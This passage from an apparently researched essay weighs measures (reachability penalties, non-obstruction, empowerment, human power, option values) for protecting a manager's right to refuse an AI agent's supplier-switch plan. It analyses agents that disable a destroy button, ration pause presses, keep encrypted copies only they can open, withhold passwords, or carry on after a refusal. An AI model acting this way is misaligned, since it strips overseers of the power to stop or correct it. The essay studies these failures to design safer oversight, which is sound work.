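| Full method | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Only losses count | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Inaction baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
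| No world model, one step ahead | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability (discounted) | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |

Each auxiliary goal gave every state a random value between 0 and 1. The agents normally had 30 of these goals, but five were enough to prevent side effects. This is good evidence that preserving some abilities tends to preserve others, at least in worlds this small. It is weaker evidence that measuring goals works better than measuring states, because Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used their baseline and also counted gains.

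The agent without a world model failed the off-switch test because Q_i assumes that the agent will do its best for goal i from the next step onwards. An agent that waits for one step could still disable the switch at the next, so disabling it now seems to make little difference. For a goal that gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent is running, with the experiment's discount factor of 0.996, the penalty was 1. A comparison with actual shutdown would have made it 250. This mistake matters to the manager because giving notice to A looks harmless if the calculation assumes that the agent will withdraw the notice tomorrow whenever that would help. The full method avoided the mistake by comparing inaction rollouts for the two choices.

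### Whose ability the penalty protects

Every Q in the formula measures what the agent can achieve. Suppose that, before deleting the history at A, the agent saves an encrypted copy that only it can open. The agent can still restore everything, so the penalty for the deletion drops from 0.5 to 0. But if a manager refuses the plan and dismisses the agent, nobody at the firm can read the copy.

The penalty can also rise when the agent helps the manager. If the agent gives the manager the password for the account at A and erases its own copy, the manager is better off, but the penalty rises because the agent can do less. An agent that kept its penalty low would therefore avoid the handover that does most to protect the manager's ability to refuse.

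The agent's ability is the right thing to measure if the agent will faithfully carry out whatever the manager decides. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, recasts preventing side effects as a game in which a person tells the agent the goal only after it has begun to act, and the agent then pursues that goal. The person can achieve whatever the agent still can by asking for it. A manager who refuses a plan because the agent has made a serious mistake may not want to depend on the agent in this way.

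Turner's idea of *non-obstruction* starts from the person instead. For each goal P in some set, it compares what the person would achieve with the AI switched on and with it switched off:

V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every P in the set

V_P is the result the person would get if P were their goal and they followed the plan they would actually adopt, given how the AI behaves. An AI is non-obstructive if the inequality holds for every goal in the set. For an approval, "on" means the situation after the partial plan, and "off" means the baseline.

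Testing for non-obstruction reveals a fault that testing for obedience misses. An agent may always stop when told to and never mislead anyone, yet work so fast that the order to stop comes too late. The manager faces an agent like this on day 15.

The condition is very strict, though. Switching on any AI obstructs the goal that nobody ever does so, and the announcement to staff obstructs the goal of spending nothing. A firm would need to choose the goals sensibly and tolerate small losses. It would also have to predict how well this manager would pursue each goal, since a contract that an experienced lawyer could escape in a week may hold the manager for a year. That prediction is harder than working out the best possible plan.

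### Counting influence in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, measure control without mentioning goals at all. They treat the link between what an agent does and what it later senses as a communication channel. *Empowerment* is the capacity of that channel, the largest amount of information about the agent's actions that could show up in its later sensor readings:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

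Here A is the sequence of actions, S is what the agent senses afterwards, p(a) is a probability distribution over action sequences, and I is mutual information in bits. Someone who can choose with certainty among k distinguishable results has log2 k bits, and this falls to 0 if they end up in the same place whatever they do.

Empowerment's lack of goals suited Klyubin and colleagues, who wanted one measure for any animal or robot. In one of their examples, an agent lives in total darkness but can produce a flash that its eyes detect. The flash adds to its empowerment even if it is useless. Counting useless options is a serious flaw when measuring what a reviewer can still achieve. If B's software let the manager pick one of 16 colour schemes, that choice would be worth 4 bits, while a free choice between staying with A and moving to B would be worth 1.

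Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that an assistant maximizing empowerment can prefer an interface with wide influence over things no goal requires to one that lets the person attain every goal they might have.

Their other main counterexample concerns swapped options. For example, an approval screen's two buttons might be wired the wrong way round, so that "refuse" approves the plan and "approve" cancels it. The manager's click still determines the outcome, which is worth 1 bit, as on a working screen, but a manager who trusts the labels gets the wrong outcome every time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that such relabelling leaves *goal revelation*, the amount an observer could learn about someone's goal by watching what happens, unchanged while the probability of attaining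 each goal falls to 0. Empowerment is never lower than goal revelation, so it can't be used to detect the fault either.

The measures disagree in ordinary cases as well as in these constructed ones. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment, goal revelation and a measure of attainment in random one-step environments that excluded both faults. The scores were correlated, but they agreed on which state was best about as often as a coin flip would.

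### Human power, step by step

The measure of attainment in that comparison comes from Heitzig and Potham. Its calculation begins with a person's *capability* for each goal g, which is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if everything has ended without it. Otherwise:

C_g(s) = γ × E[C_g(next state)]

The average E is over what happens next if the person pursues g and everyone else, including the agent, behaves as expected. The result is the probability that the person will attain the goal, discounted for delay. Human power combines the capabilities for all the goals:

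power = log2 (sum over g of C_g(s)²)

Squaring the capabilities gives more weight to goals the person can reliably achieve. Suppose a person can choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes, and all four outcomes are different. The person then has a capability of 0.5 for each of four goals. The squares sum to 1, so power is 0 bits, the same as for a person with one certain outcome and no choice. Without squaring, the sum would be 2 and power would be 1 bit, the same as for a person who could choose between two certain outcomes.

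The logarithms of the number of options in independent choices can be added together. Someone with four options in one matter and two in an unrelated one has eight combinations, and log2 8 = log2 4 + log2 2 = 2 + 1.

Heitzig and Potham derive most of this formula from axioms. For example, power must rise with each capability and must not change when an unattainable goal is added. Delaying every goal equally must not change which of two situations gives more power. Together the axioms imply that power is the logarithm of a sum of capabilities, each raised to an exponent above 1.

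The exponent ζ doesn't have to be 2, but Heitzig and Potham argue for 2 by symmetry. A person who can bring about any of k outcomes at will has log2 k bits. If chance picks one of the k outcomes whatever the person does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log2 k. They see this as the opposite situation, so it should score −log2 k, which requires ζ = 2. This is an argument from elegance, and a firm could reasonably choose another value.

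For the supplier plan, this example ignores discounting and assumes the firm will pay whatever an outcome costs. At the start, the manager can attain all four outcomes for certain, so the squared capabilities sum to 4, which gives 2 bits. Suppose that once the free withdrawal period has ended, A agrees to restore the contract only half the time. Staying with A and running both suppliers together now each have a capability of 0.5. The sum is 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5, which gives 1.32 bits. After the deletion, the manager can only move to B or to a third supplier, which gives 1 bit. The middle figure would be 1.44 with an exponent of 1.5 and 1.17 with an exponent of 3, while the other two would stay the same.

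Prices don't appear in this calculation unless the firm writes them into the goals. If the goal is "stay with A at an extra cost of at most 10,000 euros", and the firm sets the same limit for the side-by-side arrangement, both capabilities fall to 0 on day 15. Power then drops from 2 bits to 1 on the day that refusal stops being effective.

Because capability depends on how people behave, extra options can lower the score. In one of Heitzig and Potham's toy problems, a person chooses among k options and sometimes picks the wrong one. The parameter β measures how strongly the person favours the right option. With an exponent of 2, power is greatest when k is e^β − 1. If the right option is about 7.4 times as likely as any particular wrong one (β = 2), power peaks at about six options. An agent that attaches 40 alternatives to its request for approval may leave the manager with less power than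 one that attaches five.

### What the agent does after a refusal

Every capability depends partly on the agent's behaviour, because the average over next states includes whatever the agent does next. If the manager refuses, the agent might help to undo its steps, stop, or carry on regardless. An estimate of the manager's power has to assume one of these responses, and that assumption can affect the estimate more than the exponent or the discount factor does.

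Suppose again that A takes all requests through the online account and the agent has the only password. If the agent helps, it submits the manager's request the same day. If it stops, the manager has to persuade A to reset the password, and has only a 50% chance of succeeding in time. On day 15, a manager without the agent's help therefore needs both to get into the account and to have A agree, so the capability is 0.25 for each outcome that involves A.

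| Point at which the manager refuses | Power if the agent helps (bits) | Power if the agent stops (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Before notice to A | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Day 10 after notice | 2.00 | 1.32 |
| Day 15 after notice | 1.32 | 1.09 |
| After the deletion | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the agent carries on and nobody can stop it before it deletes the history, the manager has 1 bit at every point.

On day 10 the manager has lost either nothing or a third of the original power, depending only on how the agent responds to a refusal. If the approval software merely ends the run after a rejection, the right-hand column applies. To use the left-hand column, a firm needs evidence that the agent does help after a refusal, such as the result of a trial refusal, and not just that it can. The gap between the columns shows how much of the manager's power depends on the agent's help. On day 10 the firm can close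 the gap by giving the manager the password.

The manager also has to know what the agent will do. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the theory, assumes that people expect the worst action the agent hasn't ruled out, then calculates what they would attain given how the agent really behaves. A manager who fears that the agent will ignore a refusal may not bother to refuse. A binding promise to withdraw the notice on request therefore increases the manager's power, even if the agent would have withdrawn it anyway.

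Heitzig and Potham also suggest that the model an agent plans with should include a small probability that the agent breaks down or becomes corrupted. The agent then has less reason to make people dependent on it. For the manager, this means taking a weighted average of capabilities across the table's two assumptions, with some weight on the agent carrying on.

### How often to ask for confirmation

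Heitzig and Potham's theory also gives a definite answer about when an agent should act on an order. In their example, a person wants one of two things and makes a mistake with probability ε each time they speak. The agent commits itself to acting only after the person has said the same thing k times in a row, counting the original order. If the answers differ, the process starts again. Each answer takes one time step, so the person's capability for either goal is

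γ^k (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ^k (1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k))

With a 10% error rate and a discount factor of 0.99, acting on the order alone gives a capability of 0.891. Asking for one confirmation raises it to 0.964, but asking for two gives only 0.958, because the second confirmation's delay lowers capability more than its added accuracy raises it. The agent therefore acts after the order and one confirmation. An agent that maximized empowerment would have no reason to ask, because empowerment doesn't account for human error.

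The result depends on the errors being independent. Someone who approves by reflex will probably confirm by reflex too. If the manager always repeats a mistake, one confirmation gives a capability of 0.99² × 0.9, or 0.882, which is worse than not asking. The example also assumes that both options stay open while the manager answers. If the manager's last chance to withdraw the notice is today, a confirmation tomorrow would come too late, however careful the manager is.

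### When total power rises and the refusal is lost

Power is a total across goals, so gains for some goals can hide the loss that a reviewer cares about. Suppose the contract with B also gives the firm access to four specialist services, each of which some manager might want. After the deletion, the manager can attain six goals for certain: moving to B, moving to a third supplier, and using any of the four services. Power has risen from 2 bits to 2.58, even though the manager can no longer return to A with the full history. Non-obstruction would detect this loss because a gain for one goal can't offset a loss for another. A firm that reports power should therefore also list each goal for which capability has fallen.

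Gains to other people can hide the loss as well. Heitzig and Potham designed their measure for an agent that looks after many people, so they combine everyone's power into one figure:

aggregate power = −log2 (sum over people of 2^(−ξ × power))

The parameter ξ sets how much extra weight the least powerful people get. With ξ = 1, if the manager's power falls from 2 bits to 1 while that of ten staff members rises from 2 bits to 2.2 each, aggregate power increases slightly. An estimate of foreclosure should therefore use only the power of the person entitled to refuse.

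The results are more worrying when an agent pursues human power as its own objective. Heitzig and Potham analyse an agent that can disable two buttons, one that lets a person pause it and one that lets the person destroy it. The person has more power while the agent is running, because the agent helps. For most settings, the agent disables the destroy button, since destruction would remove its help permanently. It usually leaves the pause button working unless it expects the person to press it too often. In a simulation where the person had 100 bits of power with the agent's help and 90 without it, the limit was about one press in every 11 opportunities.

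An agent like this treats the most complete form of refusal as a loss to the person who wants to refuse. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this and say it is unclear whether the result is undesirable, since the agent does it only when aggregate human power increases. For a reviewer it is clearly undesirable, because the right to refuse shouldn't depend on the agent's estimate of its own usefulness. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, do not claim that any measure they compare is a safe objective by itself. A manager who reads a power score before deciding avoids this danger, as long as nobody trains the agent to raise the score.

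### Which goals should count, and how much

Heitzig and Potham give every goal the same weight because people's goals change and an AI can't reliably infer them. They therefore consider it safer to preserve people's ability to pursue whatever they might want. As with relative reachability, splitting one goal into many variations distorts the score. For some models, they avoid needing a separate list of goals by treating every possible state as a goal, but the score then depends on how finely the model divides up the world.

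Economists have argued about the same choice since at least 1990, in ranking menus of options by the freedom they offer. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) start from three plausible axioms. All menus with one option offer equal freedom, two options offer more freedom than either alone, and adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which offers more freedom. They prove that anyone who accepts all three axioms has to rank menus by counting the options, a principle they call naive. When every capability is either 0 or 1, human power is the logarithm of this count.

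Counting the manager's remaining options gives strange answers. Being able to choose only among monthly, quarterly and yearly billing from B would count as 3, while the choice the manager reserved, between A and B, would count as only 2.

Amartya Sen argues that freedom concerns the ability to achieve what people value and have reason to value, so a measure of it needs information about preferences. Foster's *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (2010) surveys several ways to include them. The simplest is to value a menu by its best option. But if the manager prefers B, losing A doesn't lower the menu's value, so the right to refuse is worthless by definition.

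Measures of freedom suit approvals better if they allow for several preferences that the person might turn out to have. One menu then offers at least as much freedom as another only if its best option is at least as good under every one of those preferences. This leaves some pairs of menus unranked. For example, when the firm loses A but gains four specialist services, a manager who wants A is worse off and one who wants a specialist service is better off. Kenneth Arrow completed the ranking by giving each possible preference a probability and averaging the value of the best option. Foster notes that Arrow's measure can reduce to counting options again if every possible preference ordering is equally likely. Equal weights are therefore also an assumption about what people want.

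*Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* examines Sen's suggestion of using preferences to supplement a measure of freedom. The combined ranking is fully consistent only if the person's preferences already agree with the freedom ranking. Otherwise, X can rank above Y and Y above Z without X ranking above Z. This is a reason to report a count of options and a weighted score separately.

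Heitzig and Potham mention that an agent could learn about a person's goals and replace the plain sum with an average weighted by how likely each goal is. This is dangerous for approvals. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 99% chance that the manager will want to move to B and a 1% chance that the manager will want to stay with A. The table shows the change in power since the start under these weights and two others, assuming the agent helps after a refusal.

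| Weights on the four outcomes | Change by day 15 (bits) | Change after the deletion (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | −0.68 | −1.00 |
| 0.99 on moving to B, 0.01 on staying with A | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.7 on staying with A, 0.1 on each of the others | −1.32 | −2.32 |

If the measure weights the manager's possible decisions by the agent's forecast of them, deleting the firm's history barely changes the result. The more confident the agent is that the manager will approve, the less the manager's ability to refuse seems to matter, even though an overconfident agent most needs review.

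It makes more sense to weight the goals by what the manager would want if the review showed the plan to be bad. In the last row, for example, a manager who has just rejected the move would mostly want to stay with A, and might occasionally want another supplier or a later move to B on better terms. These weights match the definition of an effective refusal, which also assumes that the plan has turned out badly. Setting them doesn't require predicting whether the manager will approve, but it does require thinking through what the firm would do after a refusal.

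## What asking late costs, and when to ask

The best time for the agent to ask depends on both what the manager can still choose and what the manager has learned. Reachability and human power are both highest before the agent has done anything, so a firm that used only these measures would have the agent ask at once, when the manager knows only the average result of the move. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, mostly in work on land and investment.

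### Why an irreversible step can be worth putting off

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies the choice between preserving a natural area and developing it when the future benefits are uncertain. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) takes the case of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both papers imply that people who replace every uncertain amount with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk. The averages leave out the fact that someone who waits can choose later with better information.

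A similar theory developed in finance, and Dixit and Pindyck made it widely known in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives a simple example. A firm can build a factory for $800 that will make one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has a net present value of 1,100 − 800 = $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth 0.5 × (1,500 − 727), or about $386. The firm gains about $86 by waiting, even though it gives up a year's sales.

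If the factory costs less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the sales it would lose by waiting outweigh the chance to avoid a bad investment.

In these examples, the information arrives with time whatever the decision-maker does. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* (1985). Under dependent learning, the information comes only from carrying out part of the project, as when an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil offshore. Dependent learning strengthens the case for doing some of the project, and how much to do depends on what each part reveals. In the supplier plan, for example, the manager learns nothing about B by waiting. The trial can be undone without loss and reveals everything about B, so the later steps add no information.

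### The value of asking after each step

The value of asking is the expected gain from letting the manager decide at a given point, compared with the agent carrying on without review. Carrying on is worth

0.6 × 15,000 − 0.4 × 10,000 = 5,000 euros

A manager who has to answer before the trial compares this 5,000 with the 0 from refusing, and approves. The agent would have continued without asking, so the value of asking then is 0.

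After the trial, the manager approves a good move and gains 15,000. If the trial went badly, the manager picks the cheaper of two losses, which are the cost of refusing, c, and the 10,000 from going ahead:

value of asking = 0.6 × 15,000 − 0.4 × min(c, 10,000) − 5,000

| Last step taken before asking | Cost of refusing, c (euros) | Expected result if the manager decides (euros) | Value of asking (euros) |
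|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare suppliers | 0 | 5,000, with no trial result | 5,000 − 5,000 = 0 |
| 2. Run the trial | 0 | 9,000 − 0.4 × 0 = 9,000 | 9,000 − 5,000 = 4,000 |
| 3. Announce the date | 500 | 9,000 − 0.4 × 500 = 8,800 | 8,800 − 5,000 = 3,800 |
| 4. Sign with B | 6,500 | 9,000 − 0.4 × 6,500 = 6,400 | 6,400 − 5,000 = 1,400 |
| 5. Give notice, up to 14 days ago | 6,500 | 9,000 − 0.4 × 6,500 = 6,400 | 6,400 − 5,000 = 1,400 |
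| 5. Give notice, more than 14 days ago | 16,500 | 9,000 − 0.4 × 10,000 = 5,000 | 5,000 − 5,000 = 0 |

Once the notice has lapsed, refusing no longer has any effect, so the manager approves regardless of what the trial showed. Deleting the history after that leaves the value at 0. If the agent deletes it while the firm can still withdraw the notice, the value is between 0 and 1,400, depending on what the history was worth.

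The cost of asking late is the difference between each figure and 4,000 euros. The announcement costs the manager 200 euros of expected value, the contract another 2,400, and the end of the withdrawal period another 1,400. The contract costs the manager more than the end of the withdrawal period does, even though it adds only 6,000 euros to the cost of refusing, compared with 10,000. This is because a manager who has seen a bad trial stops refusing once that cost passes 10,000 euros, so further increases make no difference.

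Fisher and Hanemann warn against treating this kind of value as a separate benefit. If the firm has valued the policy "run the trial, then ask" at 9,000 euros, that figure already includes the 4,000, so adding it would count it twice.

### Two option values

Economists use two measures of what a decision-maker gains by postponing an irreversible step. *Quasi-option value*, developed by Arrow, Fisher, Henry and Hanemann, is the value of learning if the step is postponed. The *Dixit-Pindyck option value* is the net value of postponing it. Traeger (2014) derives the exact relation between them in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*.

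Suppose the agent has just finished the trial. The firm can compare the values of four courses of action: (1) carrying on, (2) pausing to let the manager choose with the trial result, (3) pausing to let the manager choose without it, and (4) pausing only to refuse. Quasi-option value is the value of (2) minus the value of (3). The Dixit-Pindyck value is the higher of (1) and (2) minus the higher of (1) and (4), so it measures the gain over a choice between "now" and "never".

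If pausing costs nothing, both come to 4,000 euros. Now suppose that waiting for the manager costs 1,000 euros, whatever the manager then decides.

| Course of action | Waiting is free (euros) | Waiting costs 1,000 (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on without asking | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Pause, then choose with the trial result | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| Pause, then choose without it | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Pause, then refuse | 0 | −1,000 |
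| **Quasi-option value** | 9,000 − 5,000 = 4,000 | 8,000 − 4,000 = 4,000 |
| **Dixit-Pindyck option value** | 9,000 − 5,000 = 4,000 | 8,000 − 5,000 = 3,000 |

The waiting cost cancels out of quasi-option value because the firm pays it on both sides of the comparison. It lowers the Dixit-Pindyck value because that value is based on comparing waiting with carrying on, and only waiting incurs the cost.

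A formula in Traeger's working paper confirms the second result. It applies when pausing is better than carrying on and carrying on is better than never moving. The Dixit-Pindyck value then equals quasi-option value, plus the value of being able to move later without learning anything, minus the net present value of moving now. Quasi-option value is 4,000 here. With the waiting cost, being able to move later without learning anything is worth 4,000 − (−1,000) = 5,000. The net present value of moving now, compared with pausing and refusing, is 5,000 − (−1,000) = 6,000. The Dixit-Pindyck value is therefore 4,000 + 5,000 − 6,000 = 3,000.

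A firm deciding whether an agent should pause needs the Dixit-Pindyck value. Suppose the agent has already signed with B and waiting would cost 2,000 euros. The quasi-option value is still 1,400 euros, so learning is worth something. But pausing gives 6,400 − 2,000 = 4,400 euros, less than the 5,000 from carrying on, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is 0.

Both theories are simplest when the choice is all or nothing. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some conclusions change if the decision-maker can commit by degrees. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that the main conclusion still holds widely, which is that people who expect to learn more should usually keep more flexibility. In the supplier plan, the agent could sign for three months instead of twelve. If the shorter contract cost 1,500 euros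 to leave, refusing after step 4 would cost 2,000, and asking then would be worth 0.4 × 8,000 = 3,200 instead of 1,400.

### The best moment and what moves it

An agent should ask after the steps that inform the decision and before the steps that make the person's answer irrelevant. In the supplier plan, that means after the trial and before the announcement. This follows from the formula, in which the value of asking rises with steps that inform the manager and falls with steps that increase the losses from refusing, until refusal is no longer worth choosing.

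Some steps both reveal whether the move is bad and reduce what the manager can save by cancelling it. Suppose the trial detects only half of all bad moves and never raises a false alarm. After the trial, the manager has a 0.2 probability of learning that the move is bad and saving 10,000 euros, so asking then is worth 2,000 euros. If the staff's response to the announcement would reveal the other half, asking after step 3 is worth 0.4 × 9,500 = 3,800 euros, and the agent should make the announcement before asking. But if the firm would discover the other half only by using B's service under contract, asking after step 4 is worth just 0.4 × 3,500 = 1,400 euros, so the manager does better to decide after the trial, with less information.

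| Assumption changed | After the trial (euros) | After the announcement (euros) | After the contract (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 3,800 | 1,400 |
| A 0.1 probability that the move is bad | 1,000 | 950 | 350 |
| Leaving B's contract costs 12,000 | 4,000 | 3,800 | 0 |
| Leaving B's contract is free for 30 days | 4,000 | 3,800 | 3,800 |
| Trial finds half the bad moves, staff response finds the rest | 2,000 | 3,800 | 1,400 |
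| Trial finds half the bad moves, use under contract finds the rest | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,400 |

The probability that the move is bad has a larger effect on the value of asking than on when to ask. At 0.1, the agent should still ask after the trial, but if waiting costs more than 1,000 euros, asking costs more than it saves. At 0.7, the move loses 2,500 euros on average, so a manager who has to answer before the trial will refuse. Asking then is worth 2,500 euros, compared with 7,000 after a free trial. If the trial costs 5,000 euros, however, running it and then choosing gives 0.3 × 15,000 − 5,000 = −500 euros, which is worse than refusing at the outset, so the agent should ask before paying for the trial.

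### While the agent waits for an answer

The 1,000 euros for waiting has to cover more than lost time. *LHAW* (2026), a set of long tasks with missing instructions, lists three drawbacks of asking: it interrupts the person, it delays the work, and too many questions wear down the person's trust.

Some of the delay is avoidable. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that lacks a piece of information. In each period it can search for the information or get on with work that doesn't depend on it, and it can also send a question to a person who is only sometimes available. An agent with no other work should go on searching while its question waits, as long as

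q × (η + w/a) > c

Here q is the probability that the next search succeeds, η is the cost of the person's time to answer, w is the cost of each period of delay, a is the probability that the person is available in a given period, and c is the cost of a search. If a search succeeds, the person doesn't have to answer and the agent avoids an average wait of 1/a periods.

Wang and colleagues show that an agent may do better to ask sooner when it has other work to do. In one of their examples, an agent with nothing else to do searches first and asks only if the search fails. An agent with one unit of work left asks at once and, if the person is free to answer, does that work. Asking at once raises the probability that the person has to answer from 0.5 to 0.75, but it is still the optimal policy. They conclude that designers shouldn't judge agents only by how rarely they ask.

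A request for approval differs in that the agent can't get the manager's consent by searching the firm's records. But while it waits, the agent can still draft the announcement without sending it and prepare the contract without signing it. If the manager then approves, the firm has lost little time.

The length of the wait also depends on the manager's other work. If the manager is available half the time and two agents both need answers, the second waits two extra periods on average. Wang and colleagues prove that no score based on each task alone will always identify the right question to answer first. The firm therefore can't use the supplier plan alone to work out how much it loses by waiting.

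Another way to limit interruptions is to review only some of an agent's actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a formula that balances the cost of each review against harm that spreads from one unreviewed action to the next. In the book's example, the expected harm per action is about a third of the cost of a review, and the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is 78%. But a share doesn't determine which actions to review. In the supplier plan, reviewing one of the six steps may be worth anything from 0 to 4,000 euros, depending on the step.

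Delay reduces the value of asking most when there is a deadline. Suppose the agent has given notice to A, and the manager has a 0.2 probability of answering on any given day, so the average wait is five days. If the agent asks with 14 days left to withdraw the notice, the manager answers in time with probability 1 − 0.8^14, or 0.96, and asking is worth about 1,340 euros. That value falls to about 940 euros with five days left and 280 euros on the last day.

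*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes a case where the person responds one round after the AI asks, so the request gives no protection in the round when the AI makes it. An agent creates the same problem if it sends the manager a request and signs with B that day without waiting for a reply.

### When waiting is irreversible too

Putting off a decision can also close options. The OECD gives the example of climate policy. Governments that wait for better science avoid spending money they can't recover, but warming continues and may do permanent damage. They have to compare two irreversible losses, so the prospect of learning more doesn't by itself favour delay.

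In the supplier plan, suppose B's offer expires two days after the trial, and the manager has a 0.6 probability of answering by then. If the agent waits and no answer comes in time, the firm stays with A and gains nothing, so the expected gain from waiting is 0.6 × 9,000 = 5,400 euros. If the agent instead announces the date, signs with B, and asks before giving notice to A, the expected gain is 6,400 euros. Waiting is better only if the probability of an answer in time is above 6,400 / 9,000, or about 0.71.

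This calculation favours an agent that signs a year's contract without permission, which most managers would rightly object to. A better solution is to ask the manager before the trial for a conditional answer: sign if the trial goes well, and stop if it doesn't. This gives the full 9,000 euros with no wait. Asking before the trial was worth 0 in the earlier table only because the manager had to answer yes or no. To give a conditional answer, the manager has to know in advance which results would matter.

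### How quickly late answers lose their value

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much late information helps agents. The researchers took 84 task variants, each missing one piece of information, and supplied that piece at different points in the work. The table gives results for a set of short tasks that require software tools. Each score is the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

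| When the agent got the information | Goal missing | Data source missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Information about the goal lost most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through the task. Information about the data source stayed useful for longer, but agents that got it at 90% did worse than agents that never got it. Some of these groups were small, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. The experiment also tested clarifications, which help an agent finish a task, whereas a refusal stops it.

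Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a bound. The value of information at time t is at most its starting value multiplied by 1 − C(t), where C(t) is the fraction of actions so far that depend on the missing information. This bound is too low for the supplier plan. After the announcement, one step out of three depends on the decision to move, so the bound is 4,000 × 2/3, or about 2,670 euros, while the true value is 3,800 euros. The bound assumes that nobody can undo a committed action, but the firm can correct the announcement for 500 euros. For approvals, adding up the prices of the steps works better than counting them.

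The same study also measured when agents ask questions on their own. Three models from 2025 each worked through 100 sessions with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Both averages are far too late for asking about a missing goal.

### Asking for help before a permanent mistake

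The calculations for the supplier plan depend on known probabilities and prices. Researchers in learning theory have studied the harder case of an agent that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings. They illustrate it with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't find out which is which without risking a permanent mistake, so it needs outside help.

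In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent can ask a mentor, who shows it what they would do in the current situation. The agent's score is the probability that it never causes a catastrophe, which is the product of its chances of avoiding one in each round. Small risks add up quickly, so an agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without a catastrophe.

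Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. They also prove that if an agent asks mainly in unfamiliar situations, both its rate of asking and its extra risk compared with the mentor can fall to zero over time. This second result assumes that the mentor's way of deciding is learnable in a technical sense, and that an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones.

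*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that also have to earn high rewards. The agent's total reward falls short of the mentor's by an amount that grows no faster than roughly T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions describing a situation. With ten dimensions, halving the guaranteed limit on the average shortfall per step takes about four million times as many steps. The theorem proves that safe learning with a mentor is possible, but a firm could not rely on the guarantee over any realistic period.

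*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a different way to make an agent cautious. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes a very large loss is possible. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it has little to gain from an untried scheme and a lot to lose. If its predicted value falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own policy will not cause any sufficiently simple kind of event unless a mentor has caused one before. This would help with the first deletion of an archive, but after a mentor has deleted one, the guarantee no longer covers deletions in general. The agent is also a theoretical ideal that no computer can run exactly.

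If no mentor is available, an agent can decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that abstains in unfamiliar cases and learns only where it can be sure that a mistake won't be catastrophic. This works if abstaining is safe, but an agent that abstains after giving notice to A lets the withdrawal period run out.

In both of Plaut and colleagues' models, the mentor answers before the agent acts, so neither model includes losses from waiting for a slow reviewer. The agents also ask only to learn what to do. An agent that has seen a manager approve ten similar moves may therefore stop asking about the eleventh, even though the manager reserved that decision too.

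### A right to refuse that the reviewer would never use

The value of asking has the same limitation. If the manager would approve whatever the trial showed, the value is 0 at every step, and a firm that used no other measure would let the agent finish the plan without asking. On day 15 after notice, refusing is already too expensive, so deleting the history doesn't reduce the value of asking, although it destroys something the firm can never get back. Under Traeger's definitions, too, an option that nobody would exercise is worth 0.

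People can have good reasons to want a choice they don't expect to use. The manager may be accountable for the decision, or may think it isn't the agent's to make. The value of asking leaves these reasons out, so I think the objection is correct, but only against using that measure alone. A firm can report the value of asking beside a measure of the manager's options. The table uses human power for this second measure, assuming as before that the agent helps after a refusal and that A restores a lapsed contract half the time.

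| Point at which the agent asks | Value of asking (euros) | Human power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 0 | 2.00 |
| After the trial | 4,000 | 2.00 |
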